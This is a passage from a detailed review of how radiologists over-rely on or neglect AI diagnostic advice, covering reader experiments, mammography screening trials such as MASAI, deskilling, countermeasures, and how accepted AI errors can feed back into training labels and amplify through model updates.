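Students lost more than twice as much accuracy as qualified radiographers when the AI was wrong, and both groups gained about the same when it was right. Students also said more often that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds (32.7% of responses, compared with 19.3%). The gain with correct advice was statistically significant. Rainey and colleagues report no significant decline with wrong advice, and accuracy varied widely between examinations, so the losses are less certain than the gains.

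The heat map alone seems to have been unhelpful on examinations with an abnormality. Students' accuracy on those examinations fell from 63.3% to 50.7% after they saw the heat map, then rose to 59.9% after they saw the AI's diagnosis. A heat map centred on the wrong part of the bone could draw attention away from a fracture, but the study did not test this explanation.

These losses are much smaller than the gaps in Dratsch's study. Committing to a first opinion may have protected the participants, but they also had less reason to trust the AI. On a scale from 0 to 5, students' average trust fell from 4.1 at the start to 3.4 at the end, and qualified radiographers' from 3.9 to 3.2.

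AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study, led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, that compared showing AI advice before and after radiologists formed their own opinion. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling them. The radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when the advice came first, and changed to the wrong answer in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when it came second. The difference is too small to show that forming an opinion first protects radiologists from wrong advice. Heat maps roughly halved both rates.

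Pesapane's team classifies the second kind of error as anchoring, but it is closer to automation bias, with the advice arriving after the readers had formed an opinion. Anchoring usually means keeping a first opinion, and these readers gave up a correct one for a wrong recommendation.

Readers who revise a rating after seeing AI output are not always deferring to the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents why they had revised their ratings. Some said the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, so they had looked at the image again and found new evidence. Others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so they were relying mainly on its output. When residents changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was trust in the AI.

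### Which error is commoner, and what experience protects against

None of these experiments measures how often either error happens in routine work, because the researchers chose how often the AI would be wrong. The number of errors also depends on how many opportunities there are for each. The example hospital has 950 false flags a month but 50 unflagged findings. If its radiologists wrongly acted on 5% of the false flags, they would make about 48 errors of commission. In the earlier example, they added 30 of the 50 unflagged findings to their reports. If reliance on the tool reduced this by the same proportion as in Taib's study, they would add about 16 and miss 14 more patients.

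There are therefore probably more errors of commission than of omission at such a hospital, even if readers are more easily misled when the AI fails to flag a finding. Errors of commission are also easier to discover, because a follow-up scan will often show that nothing was there, whereas patients with missed findings usually go home without further tests.

Experience seems to protect readers better against AI's false marks than against its missed findings. The false marks in Kim's study were all on normal structures, such as a loop in an artery, that a neuroradiologist has often seen but a beginner may not recognize as normal. When AI leaves a cancer unmarked, experience helps only if the reader still searches carefully and trusts what she sees. Taib's readers were experienced, and without AI they found most of the cancers it had left unmarked.

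The evidence for this contrast is weak, however, because it comes mainly from comparing aneurysms in one study with breast cancers in another, and Taib and colleagues tested no beginners. Experience also did not fully protect readers against explicit wrong advice. In Dratsch's study, more than half of the very experienced readers' ratings were wrong after a wrong suggestion. In Pesapane's, the most experienced readers followed wrong advice in 30.0% of the cases where it came first, compared with 41.7% for the least experienced, though each of these groups had only two radiologists. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is also partly a matter of judgement, so a suggestion off by one category may be harder to reject than a mark on a normal artery.

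### Case mix, simulated AI and reading order

The five experiments differ in ways that affect the size of their results.

| Study | Cases with wrong AI output | Source of the AI output | Order of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | Invented by the researchers | Ten correct suggestions, then the test cases |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 of 20 | Commercial tool | Half the cases with AI in each session |
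| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | Commercial tool | All cases without AI, then all with it |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 | Research model | Alone, then heat map, then diagnosis |
| Pesapane, in AuntMinnieEurope | 60 of 200 altered | AI output, partly altered | Without AI, then with AI, then with heat maps |

The AI advice in these experiments was wrong far more often than in routine work, at 30% to 50% of images compared with about 10% for the tool at the example hospital. Researchers need many errors to study them with few readers, but frequent errors may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. On the other hand, participants may have taken less care than usual because their answers did not affect patients.

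High rates of wrong advice in experiments also distort the apparent balance between benefit and harm. Kim and colleagues assume an aneurysm prevalence of 2% and a tool with 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity. Out of 1,000 patients, 20 would have an aneurysm, and the tool would wrongly flag about 162 of the others. If residents reacted as they did in the experiment, they would find about six more aneurysms with the tool and order about 65 more unnecessary MRI scans. In the experiment, the benefit and harm looked almost equal. In practice, residents would see about nine false flags for every true one, and they might soon learn to dismiss more of the flags.

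Mammography screening differs even more from the test sets. Two-thirds of Taib's 60 mammograms showed cancer, compared with about 0.4% in North American screening, according to Harvard researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). At that rate, a reader whose tool detects 90% of cancers would see one cancer missed by the tool in every 2,500 mammograms. Wolfe adds that readers miss more as disease becomes rarer. Readers could therefore miss a higher proportion of cancers in routine screening than in the experiment, with or without AI.

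Simulated advice lets researchers decide when the AI is wrong, but real tools do not make errors at random. Their errors may fall on images that people also find difficult or on ones they find easy. Before seeing any marks, Taib's readers had recalled most of the healthy women whom the tool wrongly marked. Rainey's participants were more accurate on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right. Wrong advice can do more damage when readers would have been right without it, so the effect sizes from the two studies are not directly comparable.

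Rainey's participants saw the same images several times, and some might have changed their minds on a second look even without AI output. Many also used poor screens, with 43% taking part on a mobile phone. Kim and colleagues controlled better for repetition by including scans with and without AI in each session. But they told readers to look at the AI marks before the original images, which probably increased their influence. The results may not apply to a tool that shows its output only after the first reading.

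None of the experiments followed readers long enough to see how reliance develops. Taib's readers had little experience with AI and might have become more sceptical after seeing it fail, or more trusting after months of good results. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a reliable system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update to the AI or the mammography machine.

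## Reader independence in larger studies and in screening

The experiments with wrong AI advice involved 6 to 94 readers, and the researchers made sure that the AI was often wrong. In a much larger experiment without planted errors, radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but their answers still depended on it and its mistakes misled them.

### Too little weight on the AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest radiographs from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the image alone, or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both, and gave their own probability for each finding. The reference standard was the average of the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists.

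On its own, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of radiologist and AI would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the gap between the radiologists' answers and the AI's by 18% but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their errors by 4%.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's output helped when it was a confident prediction that a finding was absent and did harm when the prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but it reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

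Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern by two errors in combining evidence. In simplified form, a radiologist who sees the AI's score should update her opinion like this:

log odds after = log odds before + w × log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's score is if the finding is present than if it is absent, given what the radiologist has already seen in the image. The correct weight w is 1. In this framework, a higher weight is automation bias and a lower one is *automation neglect*. The second error is to treat the AI's score as independent of the radiologist's own reading, although both come from the same image.

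Suppose 10% of patients have a finding, so the odds are 1:9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common in patients with the finding, which raises the odds to 4:9, or 31%. The AI has reacted to the same shadow, and its score is also four times as common in those patients. The score adds no information, so she should stay at 31%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she quadruples the odds again, to 16:9, or 64%. If she gives it less weight than independent evidence would deserve and only doubles the odds, she still moves too far towards the AI, to 8:9, or 47%.

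The model that best fitted the data included both errors. Automation neglect alone could not explain why the AI sometimes did harm, because a radiologist who only underweights useful evidence still gains a little from it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect. Radiologists who underweight the AI's advice are still influenced by it, so their answers are not independent labels.

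### Who benefits, and when

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed data from 140 radiologists in the same project, covering 15 diagnostic tasks. They measured error as the absolute difference between a radiologist's probability and the expert panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points. With AI, error fell by 1.4 points for the radiologist who improved most and rose by 1.3 points for the one who worsened most. The range was much wider for judging whether a radiograph was abnormal at all, from a 5.6-point fall in error to an 8.9-point rise.

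Yu and colleagues found that neither years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging, familiarity with AI tools nor skill without AI predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI. When they measured skill and benefit on the same cases, weaker readers seemed to benefit more, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used different cases. Using the same cases can mislead because a radiologist who happens to do badly on them without AI will probably do better the second time, with or without help. This is a reason for caution about the contrasts between beginners and experts in the smaller experiments, although those experiments used other tasks and other kinds of advice.

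The AI's accuracy mattered more. Radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, but grew by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. Only 371 observations were more than 80 points off, compared with 176,130 within 20 points, so these large losses had little effect on the overall average.

Radiologists' errors grew by 3 to 5 points when the AI overestimated a probability by 20 to 60 points, and shrank by 2 to 3 points when it underestimated by the same amount. This seems to conflict with the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, in which readers missed cancers that the AI had not marked. One possible explanation is that radiologists working alone tended to estimate these probabilities higher than the panel did, so a low score happened to correct them. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mental mechanism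 from the result.

### Agreement in routine work

Radiologists may behave differently when they use a tool for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* covers 117,063 scans from before and after a large academic health system introduced the tool for lung-artery clots. Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

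Radiologists may have learned from patients' later tests that the flags were usually right, or they may have begun checking them less carefully. The hospital may also have encouraged agreement, since a missed clot can lead to a lawsuit. The data cannot separate these explanations because the flags were compared with the diagnosis in the radiologist's own report. Independently re-reading accepted flags from both years would help, since growing automation bias should leave more false flags among those from the later year.

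Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while the median radiologist's rejection rate had fallen from about 20% to zero. The zero is less striking because a typical radiologist would have seen only about seven flags a year. But a radiologist who accepts every flag cannot help the hospital find the wrong ones.

Frequent disagreement with the AI does not prove careful checking either. Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of the AI's alerts agreed with 91% of its positive results. Those who hovered over 8% of alerts agreed with 81%, as did those who hovered over 45%. The 8% group may have ignored the tool, while the 45% group may have examined its results closely.

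### Correcting an AI first reader

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The mammograms already carried a first reader's marks, which came from a commercial AI for a random half of the cases and from one of five other radiologists for the rest. The AI's marks looked the same as the radiologists', and the second readers learned the source only half the time.

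The table combines AI and human first reads. Each of the 1,760 readings is one second reader's decision about one breast.

| First read | Readings | Second reader's response |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found 20 |
| Flagged a healthy breast | 394 | Cleared 193 |
| Found a cancer | 316 | Dismissed 13 |
| Cleared a healthy breast | 998 | Flagged 55 |

Second readers reversed about half of the false flags but found only 38% of the missed cancers. When Sossavi and colleagues compared first reads that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were 2.14 times as high after an AI first read as after a human one. The difference came mainly from AI false flags.

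Second readers may have been more sceptical of the AI, whose error rates they had seen beforehand. But the AI's false marks may also have been easier to recognize. The readers cleared 63% of its false marks on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. Disclosing the first reader's identity raised the share of examinations with a corrected error from 13.6% to 19.1%. Both rates combine human and AI first reads, so they do not show that the word "AI" made readers more alert.

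Scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged, most of them small masses or faint asymmetries. Each half of the study included roughly 184 readings of breasts with cancer, so these dismissals lowered sensitivity after an AI first read by about seven percentage points. They account for the whole gap between final sensitivity after an AI first read (85.2%) and after a human first read (90.7%).

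Final accuracy was also lower when the AI read first (80.8%, compared with 85.0%), because the AI had flagged more healthy breasts. The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison and knew the AI's typical weaknesses, so they may have behaved differently from readers in a screening programme. One author works for the manufacturer.

### From computer-aided detection to MASAI

US breast screening clinics widely adopted *computer-aided detection* (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, after the FDA approved the first system in 1998. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) found that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at clinics that introduced CAD. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read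 with CAD and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. Among radiologists who had worked both ways, the odds of detecting a cancer that was present were about half as high with CAD. Neither study was randomized, so differences between clinics or patients may have contributed, but the lower odds of detection could also result from radiologists relying on the absence of marks.

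Current AI is much more accurate, and the trial evidence is much better. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026), readers looked at each examination first without the AI's marks and then with them.

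Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but it met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was not substantially worse. Sánchez adds that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

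*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also cites non-randomized studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. The evidence that AI can improve screening overall is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it harms readers' judgement.

### How a good result can include automation bias

Both can be true at once, because the AI is right about most cancers. In the hypothetical example below, the AI flags the cancer in 900 of 1,000 women who have it and misses it in 100. The totals match the sensitivities in MASAI, but the split between the first two rows is invented. The second row assumes the same proportional loss as in the study by Taib and colleagues.

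| | Women with cancer | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the cancer | 900 | 678 | 772 |
| AI misses the cancer | 100 | 60 | 33 |
| Total | 1,000 | 738 | 805 |

The programme finds 67 more cancers, a clear benefit, but the readers find 27 fewer of the cancers that the AI misses. Those are the cases where the AI most needs correction. A trial that reports only the total number of cancers found cannot rule out such a drop in what readers catch.

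Researchers could look for the effect by running the AI afterwards on the control group's mammograms and comparing how often readers in each group had found the cancers that the AI missed. Even a trial as large as MASAI would have only about 40 such cancers in each group if the AI missed one in ten. MASAI readers may also have been less vulnerable than Taib's because they examined the images before the marks appeared.

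Other screening studies keep the radiologists' readings fully independent. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists did not see the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected them. The initial readings could therefore be used to check the AI, but the conference decisions could not. Sossavi and colleagues cite evidence that conference participants gave less weight to AI flags than to radiologists' flags.

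### Loss of unaided skill

Automation bias affects readings made with AI. A loss of skill, or *deskilling*, would also affect readings made without it, including a first look before the AI's marks appear or a later re-reading by someone who cannot see the AI output. Both checks depend on readers who can still find disease unaided.

The one direct study Sánchez found in his search concerns colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share of procedures in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth. Changes in the patients or the season could also have caused the drop, and three months is too short to show whether it lasts.

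Radiology lacks comparable direct evidence. Reading a still image differs from steering a camera through the bowel, so the Polish effect may not be the same size in radiology. The radiologists at the example hospital find 30 of the 50 cases that the tool misses each month. If their unaided detection fell by a fifth, they would find 24, even if they paid no attention to the AI. The hospital would then have fewer corrections to show what the tool misses.

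### Countermeasures for readers

Reading the image before seeing the AI's output has some experimental support, mainly as a way to preserve an independent judgement. In one of the designs used by Agarwal and colleagues, 35 radiologists assessed each case without AI and then again with it. The researchers found no evidence that reading order affected diagnostic quality. In the Milan study, forming an opinion first gave no clear protection from wrong advice. MASAI used this reading order and had good results, but it had no comparison group that saw the AI's marks immediately.

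Showing readers how confident the AI is has not reliably protected them. The radiologists in the chest radiograph experiment saw probabilities, not just flags, and still became less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Confidence figures also fail when the AI is wrong with high confidence, as it was in the cases where radiologists' errors grew by 16.8 points. Sossavi and colleagues suggest displaying confidence scores or making marks more or less prominent, but tested neither.

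The evidence on explanations is mixed. Heat maps seemed to help the radiologists in Milan but to mislead the student radiographers in Rainey's study. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared several displays, including heat maps and retrieved examples, among 69 physicians. Accuracy was lower with every display on cases the AI got wrong, but it was also lower on those cases among physicians who saw no AI prediction. Those cases were apparently harder for everyone, so the AI's advice cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy.

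Training is often recommended but has had limited success. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, solved written cases with a language model's help. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions reasoned less accurately. Because every participant had been trained, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 example cases with AI output and tested their understanding of the instructions, but the radiologists still misjudged how much weight to give the AI's output.

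Accountability measures have so far only been proposed. Sánchez supports a recommendation that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, giving a reason other than that the AI gave it. This would give a hospital better information than a click, but it might also make radiologists even more reluctant to record a disagreement.

Another proposal is to insert test cases into the normal worklist. A hospital would use images with known diagnoses, including some on which the AI is wrong, and tell readers afterwards how they did. Airport security services already add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage for a similar purpose. In radiology, the cases would have to look real, and the hospital would have to ensure that no test report could enter a patient's file. Whether test cases would reduce automation bias remains to be tested.

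Yu and colleagues propose testing each radiologist with the AI on representative cases before deciding whether to provide it, since experience does not predict who will benefit. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol suggest instead that radiologists and AI divide the cases and work together less often, as Radiology Business reports in *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Agarwal and colleagues similarly calculated from their data that the best policy would leave most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, unless radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly. However, the hospital would have no reader's judgement on the cases that the AI decided alone, and would need another source of labels to check the tool.

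## How accepted errors become training labels

When radiologists accept an AI tool's errors, those errors enter the hospital's records as diagnoses. If someone later updates the tool on these records, the next version may learn to repeat the errors. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a model's output influences the data later used to update or assess it. *Error amplification* occurs when a model's errors grow because earlier errors have entered its training labels.

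The argument that this could happen in radiology has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Readers accept some of the AI's errors.
2. The hospital records the accepted errors as labels.
3. Updates fit the model to those labels.
4. No independent evidence of the true diagnosis corrects them.
5. The errors therefore grow from one version to the next.

All four premises are open to dispute, and even if they are true, the amount of growth depends on the numbers.

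### Counting the recorded labels

So far, the radiologists at the example hospital have dismissed all 950 false flags each month. Suppose they come to rely on the tool and accept half of these false flags. They still accept all 450 true flags, but they find only 10 of the 50 cases that the tool misses, down from 30.

| | Images | Recorded as positive |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 450 | 450 |
| False flags | 950 | 475 |
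| Findings the tool missed | 50 | 10 |
| Clear images without a flag | 8,550 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 935 |

The database now contains 935 cases labeled positive, although only 500 patients have the finding. More than half of the positive labels are wrong, and 40 patients with the finding are labeled normal.

Anyone who recalibrates the tool on these labels will conclude that the prevalence has risen from 5% to 9.35%. The intercept shift described earlier then multiplies the odds of every score by this factor:

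(935 / 9,065) / (500 / 9,500) = 1.96

A score of 20%, which was correct before the update, becomes 33%.

If the hospital keeps its threshold, the higher scores produce more flags, and the readers record still more false positives. The next table shows this over several updates, assuming that the logits follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier drift example, and that readers keep accepting half of the false flags and finding a fifth of the missed cases.

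| | Positives recorded before the update | New value of an original 20% score | False flags a month | Cases the tool misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | – | 20% | 950 | 50 |
| First update | 935 | 33% | 1,460 | 31 |
| Second update | 1,210 | 39% | 1,730 | 24 |
| Third update | 1,350 | 42% | 1,850 | 22 |
| After many updates | 1,460 | 45% | 1,950 | 20 |

The false flags double and then level off, because the readers still reject half of them. If the readers accepted every flag, they would rise to about 3,900 a month. The tool also misses fewer cases as it flags more images. The hospital could have made that trade-off deliberately by lowering the threshold, but here it happens because the records are wrong.

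The direction of the change depends on which errors readers accept. If they accepted none of the false flags, the hospital would record 460 positives, and recalibration would lower a correct 20% score to just under 19%. If they accepted 40 of the 950 false flags, these would offset the 40 unrecorded findings and the total would be 500, so an intercept shift would change nothing. However, 80 labels would still be wrong, and a network retrained on the hospital's labels could learn from all 80 errors.

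### Disputing the premises

In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved. But wrong output still affects them. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a study of chest radiographs, readers missed far more abnormalities when the AI wrongly reported none. At the example hospital, accepting more than about 4% of the false flags is enough to inflate the number of positives in the records.

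Mistakes induced by the tool follow the tool's own pattern, unlike the mistakes that radiologists made before AI and the imperfect labels that developers have always used to train models. If two radiologists working alone each miss a tenth of the nodules behind the heart, but miss different ones, most such nodules still get the right label. But if both tend to overlook the nodules that the tool leaves unmarked, the labels are wrong on exactly the images where the model most needs correction.

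The second premise is weaker for false positives than for missed findings, because follow-up tests expose false positives more often. But a clear CT scan corrects a false nodule label only if somebody links the result to the original radiograph. Otherwise, software that extracts labels from the first report will still find the word "nodule". If follow-up corrected all 475 false positives at the example hospital but none of the 40 omissions, the tool's scores would drift down and it would miss more cases.

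As for the third premise, most radiology tools are locked, and a manufacturer can check its labels before training on them. Required pre-release tests could also stop a bad update. The argument therefore applies mainly to tools adjusted on routine labels without such checks, as might happen when a hospital recalibrates its own tool.

The objection to the fourth premise is that radiologists' feedback itself corrects the model. *MEDebiaser* (2025) describes a system built on this idea, in which physicians and an image classifier repeatedly exchange feedback. Having physicians reduce the model's biases step by step is a design goal rather than a result.

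Overrides can give the model information it lacks. In the example, the readers dismiss 475 false flags and add 10 missed findings, and all 485 overrides are right. All the wrong labels come from cases where the reader agreed with the tool. A hospital could therefore train only on overrides, but 98% of them would teach the model to give lower scores. It would also have to know that its readers' overrides were correct, which a real hospital cannot assume.

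### Simulations on intensive-care records

The main evidence that errors can grow comes from simulations using intensive-care records. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used data on about 31,000 stays at a Boston hospital over more than two decades. About 10% of the patients died. The models predicted death from vital signs and blood tests, without images.

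They imagined a model that wrongly predicts a patient's death. The doctor believes it and switches the patient from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The hospital's records then agree with the model. For each batch of new patients, the simulation follows these steps:

1. The model predicts who will die.
2. If it predicts death for a patient who actually survived, the simulation changes the label to "died" with a probability equal to the doctor's trust in the model. With full trust, it changes every such label.
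3. All other labels stay the same. If the model wrongly predicts survival, the patient gets treatment but dies anyway, so the error does not alter the record.
4. The researchers update the model on the new labels.
5. They reset the threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate, usually 20%, on the original and new data combined.

They then measured performance on separate patients with unaltered labels. With full trust, a logistic regression model's false-positive rate rose throughout 50 updates, while its AUC stayed about the same.

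Resetting the threshold did not stop the false-positive rate from rising, because the altered labels hid the false positives. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new patients would actually survive, and the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of them, a rate of 20%. The records count those 180 as deaths along with the 100 real ones, which leaves 720 recorded survivors. Since the model predicted death for none of those 720, its false-positive rate appears to be zero. To return to 20%, the researchers lower the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720. The true rate is now 324 of 900, or 36%. The AUC stays the same because the order of the patients' scores has not changed.

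Feedback loops can also lower the AUC, as happened when Adam and colleagues used a random forest. Without feedback, a random forest that they updated every year did much better than one they never updated, but with feedback it did worse.

### Why recent data alone do worst

If the researchers in the example used only the newest batch each time, the true false-positive rate would rise to 36%, 49% and 59% after the first three updates. If they instead kept 1,000 original patients with correct labels and added each new batch to them, the rate would be 28%, 33% and 36%. Some of the original survivors would have high scores and could be identified as false positives from their labels, so the threshold would not have to fall as far.

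Adam and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared ways to update logistic regression. The false-positive rate rose fastest when they made one small adjustment using only the latest batch of data. Refitting the model on the past year's data alone was also among the worst methods. The rate rose least when they kept the original training data and everything collected since.

This conflicts with the usual remedy for drift. An earlier study of the same hospital recommended refitting on the past year's data, because the model refitted that way adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. But the recent cases that are most useful for adapting to a new system are also the ones the model has influenced.

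Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared frequent small updates with occasional large ones in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. Frequent updates did more harm when the team discarded old data as new data arrived, but not when it kept all the old data. A hospital that recalibrates every month on only the previous month's reports would be using the riskier combination.

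### Trust, thresholds and larger networks

In the 2020 simulations, errors grew more slowly when doctors followed the model less often. The doctors' own false-positive rate made little difference. Adam and colleagues also tried letting trust fall as the model's false-positive rate rose. This helped when the model used gradient-boosted trees, but not when it was a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose so quickly that the model produced fewer false positives on the original training data. The simulation used that data to set the level of trust, so the doctors trusted the model more as it deteriorated.

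In the 2022 study, Adam and colleagues mostly assumed full trust, as a worst case, and added datasets on income and credit risk. They tested neural networks with up to four hidden layers. With an initial false-positive rate of 10%, network size had no clear effect. At 20%, the larger networks deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. Without feedback, the largest network eventually outperformed logistic regression. Standard methods that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely substantially reduced the deterioration.

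The initial threshold mattered too. The threshold with the best F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, gave a false-positive rate of 19% on the intensive-care data. A threshold with a slightly lower F1 score and a false-positive rate of 9% led to better long-run performance.

Adam and colleagues compared two models. The first had a 20% false-positive rate, but random corrections kept half of its errors out of the training labels. The second had a stricter threshold, which gave it a 10% false-positive rate, and no corrections. Both produced about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the first model deteriorated less. The random corrections had removed errors at every level of confidence, whereas the stricter threshold had removed only the least confident ones. Radiologists who correct only doubtful flags might therefore protect a model less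 than their number of overrides suggests.

### Which remedies worked

Both studies tested ways to remove or weaken suspect labels before an update.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Leave out every case the model predicted as positive | Best practical method on the intensive-care data in both studies |
| Leave out the surplus of positive labels at random | Nearly as good in 2020 |
| Leave out the least confident positive predictions | Worse than random removal in 2020, some benefit in 2022 |
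| Give each case a weight according to how well it fits a clean set of cases | Second best in 2022, but slowed learning when there was no feedback |
| Adjust training for the known false-positive rate | Third best in 2022, and cheap |

Adam and colleagues also tested three methods for identifying individual wrong labels. In the income data, all three found randomly placed errors, but errors from the feedback loop were harder to find. In the credit data, none of the methods found these errors more often than chance.

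The best remedy would be difficult to use in radiology. If the example hospital left out all 1,400 flagged images, it would have only 10 positive cases left for the month, which would be of little use for teaching a network how a disease looks on a new scanner. The remaining 8,590 negative labels would also include the 40 missed cases. If the hospital instead deleted 435 of the 935 positive labels at random to restore the expected total of 500, about half of the remaining positive labels would still be wrong. It would also have to assume that the true prevalence had not changed.

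They also suggest testing for feedback by checking whether the model's sensitivity, measured against the recorded labels, jumps after launch. If it does, the model's predictions may be influencing the labels. At the example hospital, the tool flagged 925 of the 935 recorded positives, so its sensitivity would appear to be 99% instead of the true 90%. They also propose recording the doctor's opinion immediately before and after the prediction for a random sample of patients.

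These results show what can happen in simulations with fixed rules, where no doctor took part and only false positives could change the labels. Adam and colleagues call the 2020 scenario a worst case and warn that the 2022 results may not hold for other models and datasets.

### When the growth has a limit

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, derived a condition under which feedback cannot increase a model's bias without limit. In each round, the training data grow by *m* cases with independent human labels and *k* cases that the current model has labelled. Let δ be the largest amount by which training makes the model's predictions more biased than the data it learned from. The total bias then never exceeds

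((m + k) / m) × δ

They illustrate δ with photographs of female health workers, two-thirds of whom are nurses and the rest doctors. Nothing in the pictures distinguishes nurses from doctors. A model that always chooses the likelier answer labels them all as nurses, so its labels are more biased than its training data. A model that answers "nurse" for a random two-thirds preserves the original proportions, so δ is zero and the loop is stable.

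At the example hospital, the relevant bias is the difference between the share of images labelled positive and the true share. Suppose readers who haven't seen the AI output label 500 of the 10,000 images each month, and the other 9,500 labels repeat the tool's flags. The factor (m + k) / m is then 20. If the readers label 5,000 images independently, the factor is 2. With no independent labels, the formula sets no limit.

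The other term, δ, is at least nine percentage points for a tool like this, which flags 14% of images when 5% show the finding. Even if half of the labels were independent, the formula would allow a bias of 18 points or more. Detection tools are designed to flag more patients than have the disease, so this result offers little protection to a hospital that treats their flags as labels. Well-calibrated probabilities would be safer labels because on average they match the true prevalence.

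The formula also requires the images to come from the same source throughout, so it does not cover drift. Taori and Hashimoto tested their theory on photographs and generated text rather than medical data. In one experiment, retraining increased both the model's accuracy and its bias.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, reach a compatible conclusion from theory and artificial data. They connect the feedback loop to automation bias, where people use a model's predictions often and follow them closely. In one outcome they describe, the model's measured errors shrink towards zero because its own predictions have become part of the data.

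### When a correct prediction prevents the outcome

Correct predictions can also distort retraining data. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, doctors treat her, and she recovers. The records show a high-risk patient with a good outcome, so the next version may learn that such patients are safe. This distortion, called *contamination bias*, arises because clinicians acted on the model and changed the outcome. Adam and colleagues exclude it from their definition of error amplification because it needs different remedies.

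Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. Doctors learn from the score that a certain drug increases the risk, so they take patients off it. A score refitted to the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions will then underestimate the drug's danger.

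The original score estimates a patient's risk without any score in use. Its replacement estimates the risk when doctors act on the original. If someone keeps replacing the score in this way, each version depends on the one before:

new score = h(old score)

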